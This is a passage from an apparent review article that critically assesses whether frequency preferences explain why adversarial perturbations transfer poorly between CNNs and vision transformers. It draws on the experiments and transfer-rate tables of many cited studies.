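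A feed-forward layer processes each patch separately, but it can still affect frequencies across patches because it is nonlinear. Distorting a smooth wave adds higher-frequency waves, as the sign step does in FGSM. A ViT therefore alternates between weakening high frequencies and strengthening them. In Park and Kim's measurements, the ViT as a whole tended to reduce high frequencies and the ResNet to amplify them.

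This comparison partly controls for training, because Park and Kim trained both ResNet-50 and ViT-Tiny from scratch for 300 epochs with the same heavy augmentation. However, ViT-Tiny has less than a quarter of ResNet-50's parameters, so size may account for some of the difference.

They also found that the benefits of attention do not depend on its long range. On CIFAR-100, a ViT that could attend only to neighbourhoods of 5 × 5 patches made fewer errors than one that could attend to the whole 8 × 8 grid. Smoothing over a small neighbourhood also suppresses high frequencies, so an attention layer can be a low-pass filter without capturing anything global. Park and Kim nevertheless equate low frequencies with shape and high ones with texture, and infer that attention favours shape, which assumes premise 2 without testing it.

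### Small filters and high-frequency perturbations

Neither account covers attacks. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, link convolution to attacks through implicit bias. A large network can fit its training data with many sets of weights, and its design influences which set training finds.

One explanation builds on a theorem about linear networks, which amount to a single set of pixel weights $\beta$. If such a network has $L$ layers and its convolutions are as wide as the image, training favours solutions with a small value of $\|\hat\beta\|_{2/L}$, where $\hat\beta$ is the Fourier transform of $\beta$. These solutions tend to have a few strong frequencies and little at the others. The preference gets stronger with depth, but the theorem does not determine whether those frequencies are high or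 low.

Ortega Caro and colleagues claim that nonlinear convolutional networks share this bias towards a few frequencies, and that small filters shift it towards higher ones. They also claim that the features the network learns in turn determine the frequencies of the perturbations that fool it.

The second claim rests on the uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. For example, if the low band of a 32-pixel row is everything up to 3 cycles per row, a filter that weights all 32 pixels equally has all its energy in the low band. A one-pixel filter spreads its energy evenly across all frequencies, so 78% of it is in the high band. Even the three-pixel blur with weights (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) has 46% of its energy there.

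The blur is a small filter that favours low frequencies, so small filters must have some energy in the high band but need not have most of it there. Ortega Caro and colleagues extend the principle to whole linear networks, but they prove only that the smallest possible share of high-frequency energy rises as the filters shrink. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks come close to that minimum.

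In their first experiment, they trained linear networks on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with filters from 3 × 3 pixels up to the full 32 × 32. Networks with smaller filters had a larger high-frequency share in their weights, and adding layers widened the difference.

A second experiment used "locally connected" networks, whose filters are as small as those in convolutional networks but have separate weights at each position. Perturbations against these networks had less high-frequency energy than perturbations against convolutional networks, especially in the deeper versions. Small filters are therefore not enough to produce the extra high-frequency energy, and the same filter must also be applied across the image. This counts against the uncertainty principle as a full explanation, because the principle applies to both kinds of filter.

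In a third experiment, they hid a faint pattern for each class in one frequency band of the CIFAR-10 images, in both the training and the test set. A network that can detect the pattern should score close to 100%. The table shows the accuracy of the deeper linear networks, which score about 35 to 41% without the hidden pattern.

| Type of layer | Low-band pattern (%) | Middle-band pattern (%) | High-band pattern (%) |
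|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutions | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |
| Full-width convolutions | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Locally connected | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |

The patterns had different strengths in the three bands, so the fair comparison is between networks in the same column. Only the networks with small convolutions made full use of the middle and high bands.

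Evidence for the third claim is weaker. If a network's weights fixed the frequencies of its perturbations, the spectra of the weights and the perturbations should match closely, but their rank correlation was between 0.24 and 0.50, depending on the network. Ortega Caro and colleagues suggest that a successful attack needs to change only a few of the features a network has learned.

### Vision transformers and the sliding patch filter

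Ortega Caro and colleagues also trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 with patches of 2, 4 and 8 pixels. Perturbations against all three had more energy at low frequencies than perturbations against a ResNet-18, and larger patches shifted the perturbations toward lower frequencies.

A ViT still uses a form of convolution, because it turns every patch into a vector with the same weights, which amounts to sliding a filter across the image in steps of one patch. When Ortega Caro and colleagues gave each patch position its own weights, the perturbations moved to still lower frequencies. With 4-pixel patches, the two versions had almost the same accuracy (80.1% and 80.2%), so the comparison is a clean test of sharing weights across patches.

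The comparison with ResNet-18 is harder to interpret. Ortega Caro and colleagues write that they stopped its training near 80% accuracy to match the ViTs, but their results table lists 92%. The discrepancy matters because they also found that perturbations against a ResNet-18 shift from low to higher frequencies during training. A fully trained ResNet would differ from the ViTs in its stage of training as well as its architecture.

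Removing convolutions changed which perturbations worked best, but it did not make the ViTs robust. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and full access to the model, the attack fooled nearly every network on at least 99.7% of images. All of these tests used images at most 32 pixels wide, and an 8-pixel patch covers at least a quarter of that width.

### Patch-grid frequency and pixel frequency

The low-pass theorem concerns variation from patch to patch, not from pixel to pixel. ViT-B/16 has a grid of 14 × 14 patches. The fastest wave along a row alternates from one patch to the next, which is one cycle every 32 pixels, or 7 cycles per image. That is below the lowest cutoff discussed earlier, 11 cycles per image. Everything that Wang and colleagues call high-frequency in such a grid is therefore in the low band of the image's pixel frequencies.

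Finer detail lies within individual patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values and its vector has 768 numbers, so the embedding can keep all of the detail. That detail then becomes differences between channels, which averaging over patches does not necessarily remove.

A low-pass filter over patches can preserve fine stripes and blur broad ones, the reverse of the expected result. If stripes repeat every 4 pixels, each 16-pixel-wide patch contains exactly four cycles, so all the patches look the same. They enter the transformer with identical values, apart from the vectors that mark their positions, and averaging identical values changes nothing. If the stripes repeat every 32 pixels, neighbouring patches contain opposite halves of a cycle, and averaging weakens the difference between them.

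CNN measurements need the same caution. The last group of layers in ResNet-50 works on a 7 × 7 grid, where the highest frequency along a row has a period of 64 input pixels, so amplifying it has little to do with fine textures such as fur or brickwork.

An attacker also uses gradients, and smooth features can have uneven gradients. Suppose the attention matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.7). After many layers of pure averaging, both patches hold the same value, 0.75 times the first starting value plus 0.25 times the second, so the gradient is three times as large for the first patch as for the second. Within each patch, the gradient also depends on the embedding weights, which can vary from one pixel to the next. The theorem therefore does not establish that a ViT's gradient is smooth over pixels.

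### How much training can change

Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components*, trained ViT-B, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 with the same augmentations and tested them on ImageNet photographs with only the low or only the high frequencies left in. ViT-B did better than the ResNets on the low-frequency images and worse on the high-frequency ones, although it had the highest accuracy on the originals. As printed, the formula for the low-pass filter also lets through some very high horizontal and vertical frequencies, so the test may not separate the two bands cleanly. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that removing high frequencies hurts CNNs more than ViTs.

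Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to attention's smoothing, but their experiments show that training can reduce it. Training a ViT-B partly on a CNN's predictions raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 82.0% to 83.6%, mostly through better use of high frequencies. Among the augmentations, pasting part of one photograph into another helped most with low-frequency images, while a random mix of distortions helped most with high-frequency ones.

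They then trained ViT-B on both clean and adversarial images, with perturbations limited to 2/255. In some versions, they also restricted the perturbations to one frequency band. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 82.0% to 83.0% with high-frequency perturbations and to 83.2% with unrestricted ones, but was 81.9% with low-frequency ones. The high-frequency version also got better at recognising high-pass images. Since the architecture had not changed, attention cannot have been the only obstacle to using high frequencies.

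This does not show that training explains the whole difference. The main experiments improved only transformers, and a CNN might gain from the same treatment. A ViT that recognizes high-frequency content better also does not necessarily have a higher-frequency gradient. Ortega Caro and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks had lower-frequency perturbations than ordinary ones.

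Design changes can also help transformers handle fine detail without abandoning attention, so models grouped under "ViT" can respond to it quite differently. Swin and two other newer transformers matched ViT-B on low-frequency images and beat it on high-frequency ones. Wang and colleagues let each attention head learn how strongly to keep the varying part of its output, which raised the accuracy of a 12-layer DeiT-S from 79.8% to 80.7%.

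Architecture probably accounts for some of the frequency difference, because the difference remains when CNNs and ViTs are trained with the same augmentations, and removing a ViT's shared patch filter is enough to shift the frequencies of its perturbations. But the effect of architecture depends on the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful high-frequency content, Ortega Caro and colleagues found no difference between the spectra of their convolutional and other networks.

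These experiments do not show how much of the difference comes from architecture. Measuring this would require training CNNs and ViTs of similar size with several methods each, then comparing every model's gradient in the same frequency bands. Burgert and colleagues did part of this for visual cues by retraining the same ResNet-50, but they did not measure gradients. *Season*'s energy ratios come from one model of each kind, so they cannot separate the effect of convolution from that of training.

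## Which frequency bands fool CNNs and which fool ViTs

Premise 3 is that a surrogate's gradients reflect its frequency preference, and premise 4 is that each architecture is most vulnerable in the band it prefers. Researchers can test both without transfer by attacking a model whose gradients they know. In most of these experiments, ordinary CNNs appear more vulnerable to high frequencies than ordinary ViTs. In a few, the reverse appears true, and much of the disagreement comes from which attack was used and how the bands were measured.

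### How much gradient energy lies in the high band

The energy ratios in *Season* are the most direct evidence for premise 3. Wang and colleagues measured gradients on ImageNet and found ratios of high-band to low-band energy of 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16, which they describe as almost a twofold gap in spectral preference. The gap looks smaller as shares of the total: if the two bands account for all the energy, the high band holds 64% of it in ResNet-50 and 47% in ViT-B/16.

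Wang and colleagues do not report the cutoff, the number of images, or how they combined the images, and the method of combining them can change the result. Suppose one image's gradient has 9 units of high-band energy and 1 of low-band energy, and another's has 1 and 9. The ratio of total high-band to total low-band energy is 1, but the average of the two images' separate ratios, 9 and 0.11, is about 4.6. A few unusual images can dominate an averaged ratio, and *Season* gives no measure of spread.

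*The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026), a paper on random resizing in transfer attacks, states its frequency cutoff, which is half the maximum radius. Its score for high-frequency content uses the logarithm of each wave's strength, so it is not comparable with an energy ratio, but it puts the two models in the same order, with 0.55 for ResNet-50 and 0.37 for ViT-B/16. Adversarially trained models scored about 0.28. The paper's adversarially trained ImageNet models include ResNet-50s as well as a ViT-B, so adversarial training apparently lowered a CNN's score more than replacing the CNN with an ordinary ViT did.

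Gradients in other ViTs appear to be mostly mid-to-high frequency. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026), which presents a defence for CLIP models, reports that the mid-to-high band holds 89% of the gradient energy in CLIP's ViT-B/16, compared with 47% in Wang and colleagues' ViT-B/16. The models' training could explain the difference, but so could the definition of the band. If the low band covered a tenth of the frequencies, even white noise would have 90% of its energy in the mid-to-high band.

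Such figures may be sensitive to image size. In a larger CLIP model, the low band holds 10.7% of the gradient energy in the standard 224-pixel version and 5.2% in the 336-pixel version. If the cutoff stayed at the same number of cycles per image, the low band's share of the possible frequencies in the larger images would be only $(224/336)^2$, or 44%, of its share in the smaller ones, which alone could produce the drop.

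Premise 3 therefore has reasonable support as a comparison between a standard ResNet-50 and a standard ViT-B/16. These measurements do not show that a ViT's gradient is mainly low-frequency, or that ResNet-50's extra high-frequency energy is related to texture.

### Blurring adversarial images

Chen and colleagues tested premise 4 by measuring which frequencies an adversarial image needs to fool a model. They made most of their adversarial images with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) at $\epsilon = 8/255$. PGD is a version of the plain iterative attack that clips the image back into the permitted range after each step. They passed the original and adversarial images through a circular low-pass filter, gradually widened the circle, and recorded accuracy at each width.

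On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of four CNNs on the filtered adversarial images rose to around 40% and then fell to zero as the filter let in higher frequencies. When the filter let in only low frequencies, the CNNs did about equally well on the original and adversarial images. Three transformers, ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, followed a similar curve, but their accuracy began to fall at lower frequencies. Even with only low frequencies let in, they did 10 to 20 percentage points worse on the adversarial images than on the originals. Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images. They conclude that CNNs are vulnerable at middle and high frequencies and transformers at low and middle ones.

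However, the filter blurs the object as well as the perturbation. When the circle is narrow, a CNN may recognise so few of the blurred originals that a perturbation can't lower its accuracy by much. Suppose the perturbation makes each model lose a quarter of its correct answers. A CNN that recognises 20% of the blurred originals drops 5 points to 15%, while a ViT that recognises 70% drops 17.5 points to 52.5%. The ViT looks much more vulnerable even though the relative loss is the same.

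This could well have happened, since CNNs lost more accuracy than ViTs under strong blur in the suppression tests. Dividing the gap by the accuracy on the filtered originals would correct for it. The 40% peak also mixes two effects, because widening the circle restores the object and the perturbation together.

### Filtering only the perturbation

Chen and colleagues avoided the blur in another test, which swapped frequency bands between the original and adversarial images. Let $x$ be the original and $\delta$ the perturbation, with subscripts $L$ and $H$ for their low and high bands. An image with the adversarial low band and the original high band is

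$$(x_L+\delta_L)+x_H = x+\delta_L.$$

The photograph is intact, and only the low-frequency part of the perturbation remains. The opposite swap gives $x+\delta_H$.

On a standard ResNet-18, the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the damage, which supports premise 4 for CNNs. But Chen and colleagues report the swap only for standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18. They base their claim about transformers on the test that blurs the object.

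Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran essentially the same test on ImageNet models, including ViTs. They used the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform, to split a PGD perturbation into low-frequency and high-frequency parts, then added only one part to the photograph at a time. ViTs were less sensitive than CNNs to the high-frequency part. Feeding a ViT features from a ResNet, or adding blocks that merge neighbouring patches, reduced this advantage.

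The study used publicly available models, and the plain ViTs were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet while most of the CNNs were not. Shao and colleagues found that such pre-training did not significantly improve robustness, so this difference may not matter much here.

A harder problem is that both experiments filter the perturbation after the attack. PGD may put little energy into the high frequencies of a ViT's perturbation, and that part would then do little damage even if the ViT were very sensitive to high frequencies. To measure how much damage a band can do, an experiment has to restrict the attack to that band from the start.

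### Attacking magnitude, phase and pixels

Kim built an attack that can search this way. (This is not the group that criticised the cue-conflict test.) It starts from the Fourier transform of an image $X$, with magnitudes $M$ and phases $\phi$, and can change three things:

$$X'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left\{\mathrm{clip}(M\otimes\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\right\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}.$$

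Here $\delta_{\text{mag}}$ multiplies the strength of each wave, $\delta_{\text{phase}}$ shifts its crests, and $\delta_{\text{pixel}}$ changes the pixels directly. The clip prevents negative strengths, and a last step keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. Kim's main experiments use one kind of change at a time and search for values that minimise

$$\lambda\,L_2(X',X)-\mathrm{CE}(f(X'),y),$$

where $L_2$ measures how far the image has changed and CE is the model's loss on the correct class. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack fainter.

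The three attacks have no common $\epsilon$, so Kim compared them at equal image quality, measured by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, $10\log_{10}(1/\mathrm{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared change per pixel value. A ratio of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of 1% of the brightness range, and higher ratios mean fainter changes.

The pixel attack worked best against ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, and the phase attack worked best against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, the transformers resisted the pixel attack at least as well as the ResNets but were more vulnerable to the other two attacks. This pattern did not hold for the faintest changes, above 45 to 50 decibels.

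A phase attack tends to change low frequencies whatever the model, because the strongest waves in photographs are usually low-frequency and the same phase shift changes a strong wave more than a weak one. Shifting a wave of amplitude $M$ by an angle $\delta$ changes it by $2M|\sin(\delta/2)|$, so a shift of 0.1 radians changes a low-frequency wave of amplitude 100 by about 10 and a high-frequency wave of amplitude 1 by about 0.1. The transformers' weakness to phase attacks may therefore be a weakness to low frequencies. Despite this general tendency, the phase attack on ResNet-50 put most of its distortion into high frequencies, while on ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-S it put most into low ones.

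Kim then restricted the phase attack to either a low or a high band. Against ViT-B, the high-band attack was the least effective and the unrestricted attack the most effective. Against ResNet-50, the high-band attack did better than the unrestricted one. An unrestricted attack can leave the low frequencies unchanged, so with a perfect search it would do at least as well as the high-band attack. The search must have found worse solutions when there were more options. The success rates therefore partly reflect how well the search worked, although the contrast between the two models is still the clearest evidence for premise 4.

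Kim also proposes an explanation based on linearity. As an image moved in a straight line towards its pixel-attacked version, the features of ViT-B and Swin-B changed direction sharply. They moved much more steadily on the way to the phase-attacked version, which may make the phase attack easier. This does not rule out a frequency explanation, since the features may move steadily because the changes to the image are smooth.

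### Distillation and the evidence on phase

The attack that works best on a transformer can depend on how the model was trained. In Kim's experiments, a DeiT-S trained partly to imitate a CNN's answers, a method called distillation, was vulnerable to the pixel attack, much like the ResNets. A DeiT-S trained without distillation was more vulnerable to the phase attack. The distilled model resembled a CNN only partly, though, because the phase attack on it still distorted mainly low frequencies.

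To compare how much models use phase, Kim combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B gave the class of the phase image for 33.9% of the combinations and the class of the magnitude image for 0.3%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 2.0% and 0.1%. Kim concludes that transformers rely more on phase, but among the answers that matched either image, 95% of ResNet-50's and 99% of ViT-B's matched the phase image. The larger difference is that ResNet-50 rarely gave the class of either image, a kind of failure that shape-bias scores also don't show.

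ViT-B also kept an accuracy of 85.6% when Kim reduced every magnitude by 90%. That is weak evidence about magnitudes, because multiplying them all by 0.1 multiplies every pixel by 0.1, which darkens the picture but keeps the balance between its frequencies the same.

### A result in the opposite direction

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) tested CNNs and a ViT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs using DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's predicted class. The perturbations against ResNet-50 and BiT, a family of scaled-up ResNets trained on more data, lay mainly at low frequencies, while those against ViT-B/16 covered almost the whole spectrum. Paul and Chen take this as a sign that the ViT is robust, since an attacker has to change nearly every frequency to fool it.

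In the same paper, Paul and Chen also tested sensitivity by adding one wave at a time to 1,000 photographs and measuring the error rate for each frequency. The baseline ResNet was least stable at high frequencies, where DeepFool had put little of its perturbation. So the frequencies an attack uses are not necessarily the ones that disturb a model most when added as noise.

The median error rate across frequencies was 40.4% for ResNet-50, 16.4% for a large BiT and 7.6% for ViT-L/16. BiT is also a CNN, but its error rate was 24 points below ResNet-50's and about 9 points above the ViT's. Paul and Chen suggest that more training data and wider networks may explain the low sensitivity of both BiT and the ViT.

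### One gradient under two limits

The way an attack limits a perturbation can change the perturbation's frequencies, even when the gradient stays the same. In its usual form, DeepFool minimises the sum of squared changes, so each step is proportional to a gradient. PGD limits the change to each pixel and uses only the gradient's sign.

Taking the sign of a gradient can change whether an experimenter classifies the resulting perturbation as low-frequency or high-frequency. Suppose the gradient along a row of twelve pixels is 8, 8, 8, 8, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1. A perturbation proportional to this gradient is mostly low-frequency, with only 3% of its energy (8 units out of 264) in the alternating part. Taking the sign makes all twelve changes the same size, which raises that share to 67% and makes the perturbation mostly high-frequency.

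This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 with C&W, which penalises squared changes as Kim's attack does, and got a curve similar to PGD's. Another difference is that DeepFool stops once the image crosses the boundary, while PGD keeps increasing the loss within its allowance. No experiment described here changes only one of these choices while holding the models and images fixed.

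### Perturbations measured against the photograph

Researchers can also disagree because some measure the perturbation alone and others compare it with the photograph. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) describes the perturbations of an ordinary model as evenly distributed across frequencies, but concentrated at high frequencies relative to natural images. Both descriptions can be correct because photographs contain little high-frequency energy, so even a faint perturbation is relatively large at those frequencies.

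Zhang and colleagues use a relative measure. They split the original and adversarial images with wavelet packets and calculate the cosine similarity of the two versions in each band. If the perturbation $\delta$ is unrelated to the photograph $f$ in that band, the similarity is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\|\delta\|^2/\|f\|^2}}.$$

A low similarity therefore means that the perturbation is strong relative to the photograph, not necessarily in absolute terms. Averaged over two attacks, four CNNs and three datasets, the similarity was 0.9989 in the lower half of the spectrum and 0.7826 in the upper half. By the formula, the perturbation had 0.2% as much energy as the photograph in the lower half and 63% as much in the upper half. The perturbation would be equally strong in both halves if the photograph had about 290 times as much energy in the lower half, which is plausible because that half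 includes the photograph's average brightness.

After splitting the bands further, Zhang and colleagues found the lowest similarities in those labelled "da", "daa" and "dad", where "a" marks a low-frequency part and "d" a high-frequency part. They locate the main perturbations in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands in their abstract, but in the lower-frequency parts of high-frequency bands in their conclusion.

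The published averages fit the conclusion better than they fit the paper's description of the splits. A band's similarity should normally lie between those of its two parts. The upper half, "d", has a similarity of 0.78, between "da" at 0.68 and "dd" at 0.82. The description implies that the parts of "d" are instead "ad" at 0.93 and "dd" at 0.82, which are both above 0.78.

Even "lower-frequency part" is misleading for "da", because the bands above the first split come out in reverse order. The fastest possible wave, 4, 0, 4, 0, shows why. Its half-differences in the Haar split are 2 and 2. These do not alternate, so the next round stores them as an average, under "a". The "low" part of the high band therefore contains the fastest waves in the image. With the labels read this way, the eight bands have the following order:

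| Band | Nominal range (cycles per pixel) | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0 to 0.0625 | 0.9996 |
| aad | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 0.9713 |
| add | 0.125 to 0.1875 | 0.9385 |
| ada | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.8994 |
| dda | 0.25 to 0.3125 | 0.8506 |
| ddd | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.7702 |
| dad | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.6915 |
| daa | 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.6473 |

Similarity falls steadily as frequency rises, so the surprising result probably comes from the labelling. A perturbation with energy at all frequencies would produce the same pattern on a photograph whose energy declines with frequency. These similarities therefore do not show whether CNN perturbations lie in low bands or have most of their energy in high bands.

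Zhang and colleagues' attack gives more direct evidence about vulnerability. It changes wavelet coefficients in chosen bands, tests each trial image on the target model, and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, changing only "aaa", the slowest band, fooled the model on 95.5% of images. Changing only "daa" fooled it on 63.7%, and changing only "dad" on 82.2%, both with larger perturbations on average. In this experiment, the CNN was easiest to fool through low frequencies, contrary to premise 4. The attack uses trial and error instead of gradients, so it may not find the most damaging perturbation in any band.

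### Datasets and image size

The frequencies that fool a model also depend on its training images. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the frequency content of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, rather than being high or low in general, and differs greatly between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were sensitive to both low- and high-frequency perturbations, while models trained on Tiny ImageNet were much more sensitive to low-frequency ones. The Tiny ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' general rule for CNNs, which they also applied to that dataset.

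Image size may explain some of the conflict, because the same number of cycles per image is a much higher frequency per pixel on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Two experimenters could therefore classify waves that cover the same fraction of the object differently, one as middle-frequency and the other as low-frequency. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the position of their accuracy peak may vary with image size.

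Small images are also an awkward test of ViT-B/16, which would cut a 32×32-pixel image into only four patches. Enlarging the image to 224×224 pixels first avoids this, but it confines all of the original detail to the lowest seventh of the frequency range. Results from CIFAR-10 may therefore be weak evidence of which bands matter to the same architecture on ImageNet.

### Adversarial training moves the vulnerable band

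Adversarial training can change which frequencies a model is vulnerable to, even when the architecture stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeated their low-pass test on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and a wider ResNet. Adversarial images now lowered accuracy more than the originals did even when the filter kept only low and middle frequencies, as they had with the transformers. As the filter let in higher frequencies, accuracy settled at the models' level on unfiltered adversarial images and didn't fall sharply as it had for the standard CNNs.

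The swap test gives the same result without blurring the object. Most of the damage came from middle and high frequencies in the standard ResNet-18 and from low and middle frequencies in the adversarially trained one. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, also describes research in which adversarial training moved class boundaries further away at high frequencies and left models more vulnerable at low ones.

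In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui found a similar pattern with random noise. Adversarial training made a CNN much more resistant to noise that included high frequencies, but helped little when the noise contained only very low ones. However, their low-pass filter removed more of the noise at lower cutoffs, so the low-frequency noise was also weaker and there was less damage for adversarial training to prevent.

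Premise 4 therefore describes particular trained models better than it describes architectures. An ordinary ResNet-50 seems more vulnerable at high frequencies than an ordinary ViT-B when the attacker limits the change to each pixel or searches within a frequency band. But adversarial training can give a CNN the low-frequency weakness that the premise attributes to ViTs. It can also make the CNN a better surrogate. In Jiang and Chen's experiments, replacing a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one raised transfer success on ViT-B/16 from 34.9% to 82.3%. Success on Inception v3, a CNN, also rose, from 51.9% to 86.0%.

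## How large the transfer gap is and what else could cause it

Perturbations from ResNets fool ViTs much less often than they fool other ResNets, while perturbations from ViTs fool ResNets more often than the reverse. A frequency explanation has to account for both the gap and this asymmetry. Other explanations are possible, because the gap also changes with pre-training data, image size and the surrogate's weights, sometimes with little or no change in architecture.

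### The first transfer tables

Several studies in 2021 found the gap. Shao and colleagues ran FGSM on each of their ImageNet models and tested the resulting images on all the others. CNN perturbations rarely fooled ViTs, while ViT perturbations fooled CNNs more often. At large $\epsilon$, ViT perturbations could even fool a CNN more often than perturbations from other CNNs did.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, found the same asymmetry with Square Attack and RayS, which need only a model's outputs, not its gradients. Both attacks try changes on the surrogate and keep the ones that help. Transfer within a model family also weakened as the models got larger.

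The most detailed early figures come from Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*. For each pair of models, they chose 1,000 images that both classified correctly. They ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.062$, about 16/255, and reported the highest of the three success rates. The table gives their ImageNet results in percent, with surrogates in the rows and targets in the columns. (One passage in the paper swaps the two, but the table's caption and the worked examples agree on this layout.)

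| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | BiT-50 | BiT-152x4 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/16, 512 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 86.7 | 55.3 | 24.4 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 24.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.4 | – | 54.1 | 26.8 | 25.9 | 22.1 | 26.6 |
| BiT-50 | 24.7 | 18.7 | – | 24.9 | 9.8 | 8.4 | 11.8 |
| BiT-152x4 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 28.0 | – | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 40.8 | 27.4 | – | 89.1 | 39.6 |
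| ViT-L/16 | 43.7 | 40.8 | 40.0 | 26.9 | 90.9 | – | 64.5 |
| ViT-L/16, 512 px | 28.4 | 23.2 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 28.0 | 43.4 | – |

ResNet-50's perturbations fool ResNet-152 on 86.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 23.8%, a gap of 63 percentage points. ViT surrogates have a transfer gap too. Perturbations from ViT-B/16 fool ResNet-50 on 44.0% of images, which is almost twice as often as ResNet-50's fool ViT-B/16, but only half as often as ViT-B/16's fool the larger ViT-L/16.

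Despite these low rates, ViTs are vulnerable to direct attack. When Mahmood and colleagues used PGD directly against each of the seven ImageNet models at the same $\epsilon$, it reduced every model's accuracy to zero.

### Benchmark figures from 2026

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, covers more than a hundred attacks. The table shows some of its success rates in percent. PiT and Visformer are transformers with CNN features. PiT shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, and Visformer includes convolutions.

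| Surrogate and attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | – | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 |
| ResNet-50, MEF | – | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| ResNet-50, OPS | – | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 |
| ViT, PNA and PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 | – | 55.8 | 58.7 | 64.2 |
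| ViT, TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 61.4 | – | 61.3 | 69.2 | 75.1 |

Perturbations generated on ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM fool the other CNNs on an average of 50% of images and the transformers on 23%, a gap of 27 points. The gap varies widely between individual models. The fooling rate is only 9 points higher for Inception v3 than for Swin, but 43 points higher for VGG-16 than for the plain ViT.

Stronger attacks narrow the gap. MEF, which searches for perturbations that keep the loss high even when they change slightly, reduces the average gap to 12 points. OPS, which combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, reduces it to 4 points. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since success on the CNNs cannot rise much above 98%. But OPS still fools the plain ViT on 90.6% of images, using gradients from a ResNet-50 and without treating frequency bands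 separately.

The attacks on ViT surrogates show no clear gap. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced PNA, which ignores gradients passing through the attention weights, and PatchOut, which perturbs only some of the patches at each step. In the benchmark, the two combined fool the four CNNs on 58% of images on average and the three other transformers on 60%. TGR, which dampens extreme gradients inside the ViT, averages 69% on both groups. ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 have nearly the same design, unlike the plain ViT and Swin, which probably explains why Mahmood and colleagues found such high transfer between their ViTs.

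These figures cannot measure the asymmetry exactly because the benchmark uses different attacks for CNN and transformer surrogates. They are consistent with the conclusion of the paper that introduced PNA and PatchOut, that the features and built-in biases of CNNs and transformers may differ less than people suspect.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier research on transfer lacked systematic evaluation. It tests 23 attacks against 11 defences, including Google Cloud Vision, a publicly available image recognition service.

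### Whether frequency explains the asymmetry

Shao and colleagues suggest that high-frequency features are specific to each model, so perturbations that exploit them transfer poorly. Because ViTs are less sensitive to these features, an attack on a ViT would have to exploit features that other models share, and would transfer better. Shao and colleagues present this explanation as an assumption rather than a tested result.

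Transfer between CNNs is a problem for this explanation. If CNN perturbations mostly exploited features of a single model, they should fail on other CNNs too, but perturbations made on either ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 fool the other on almost 90% of images. The explanation would have to be that CNNs share high-frequency features with one another but not with ViTs.

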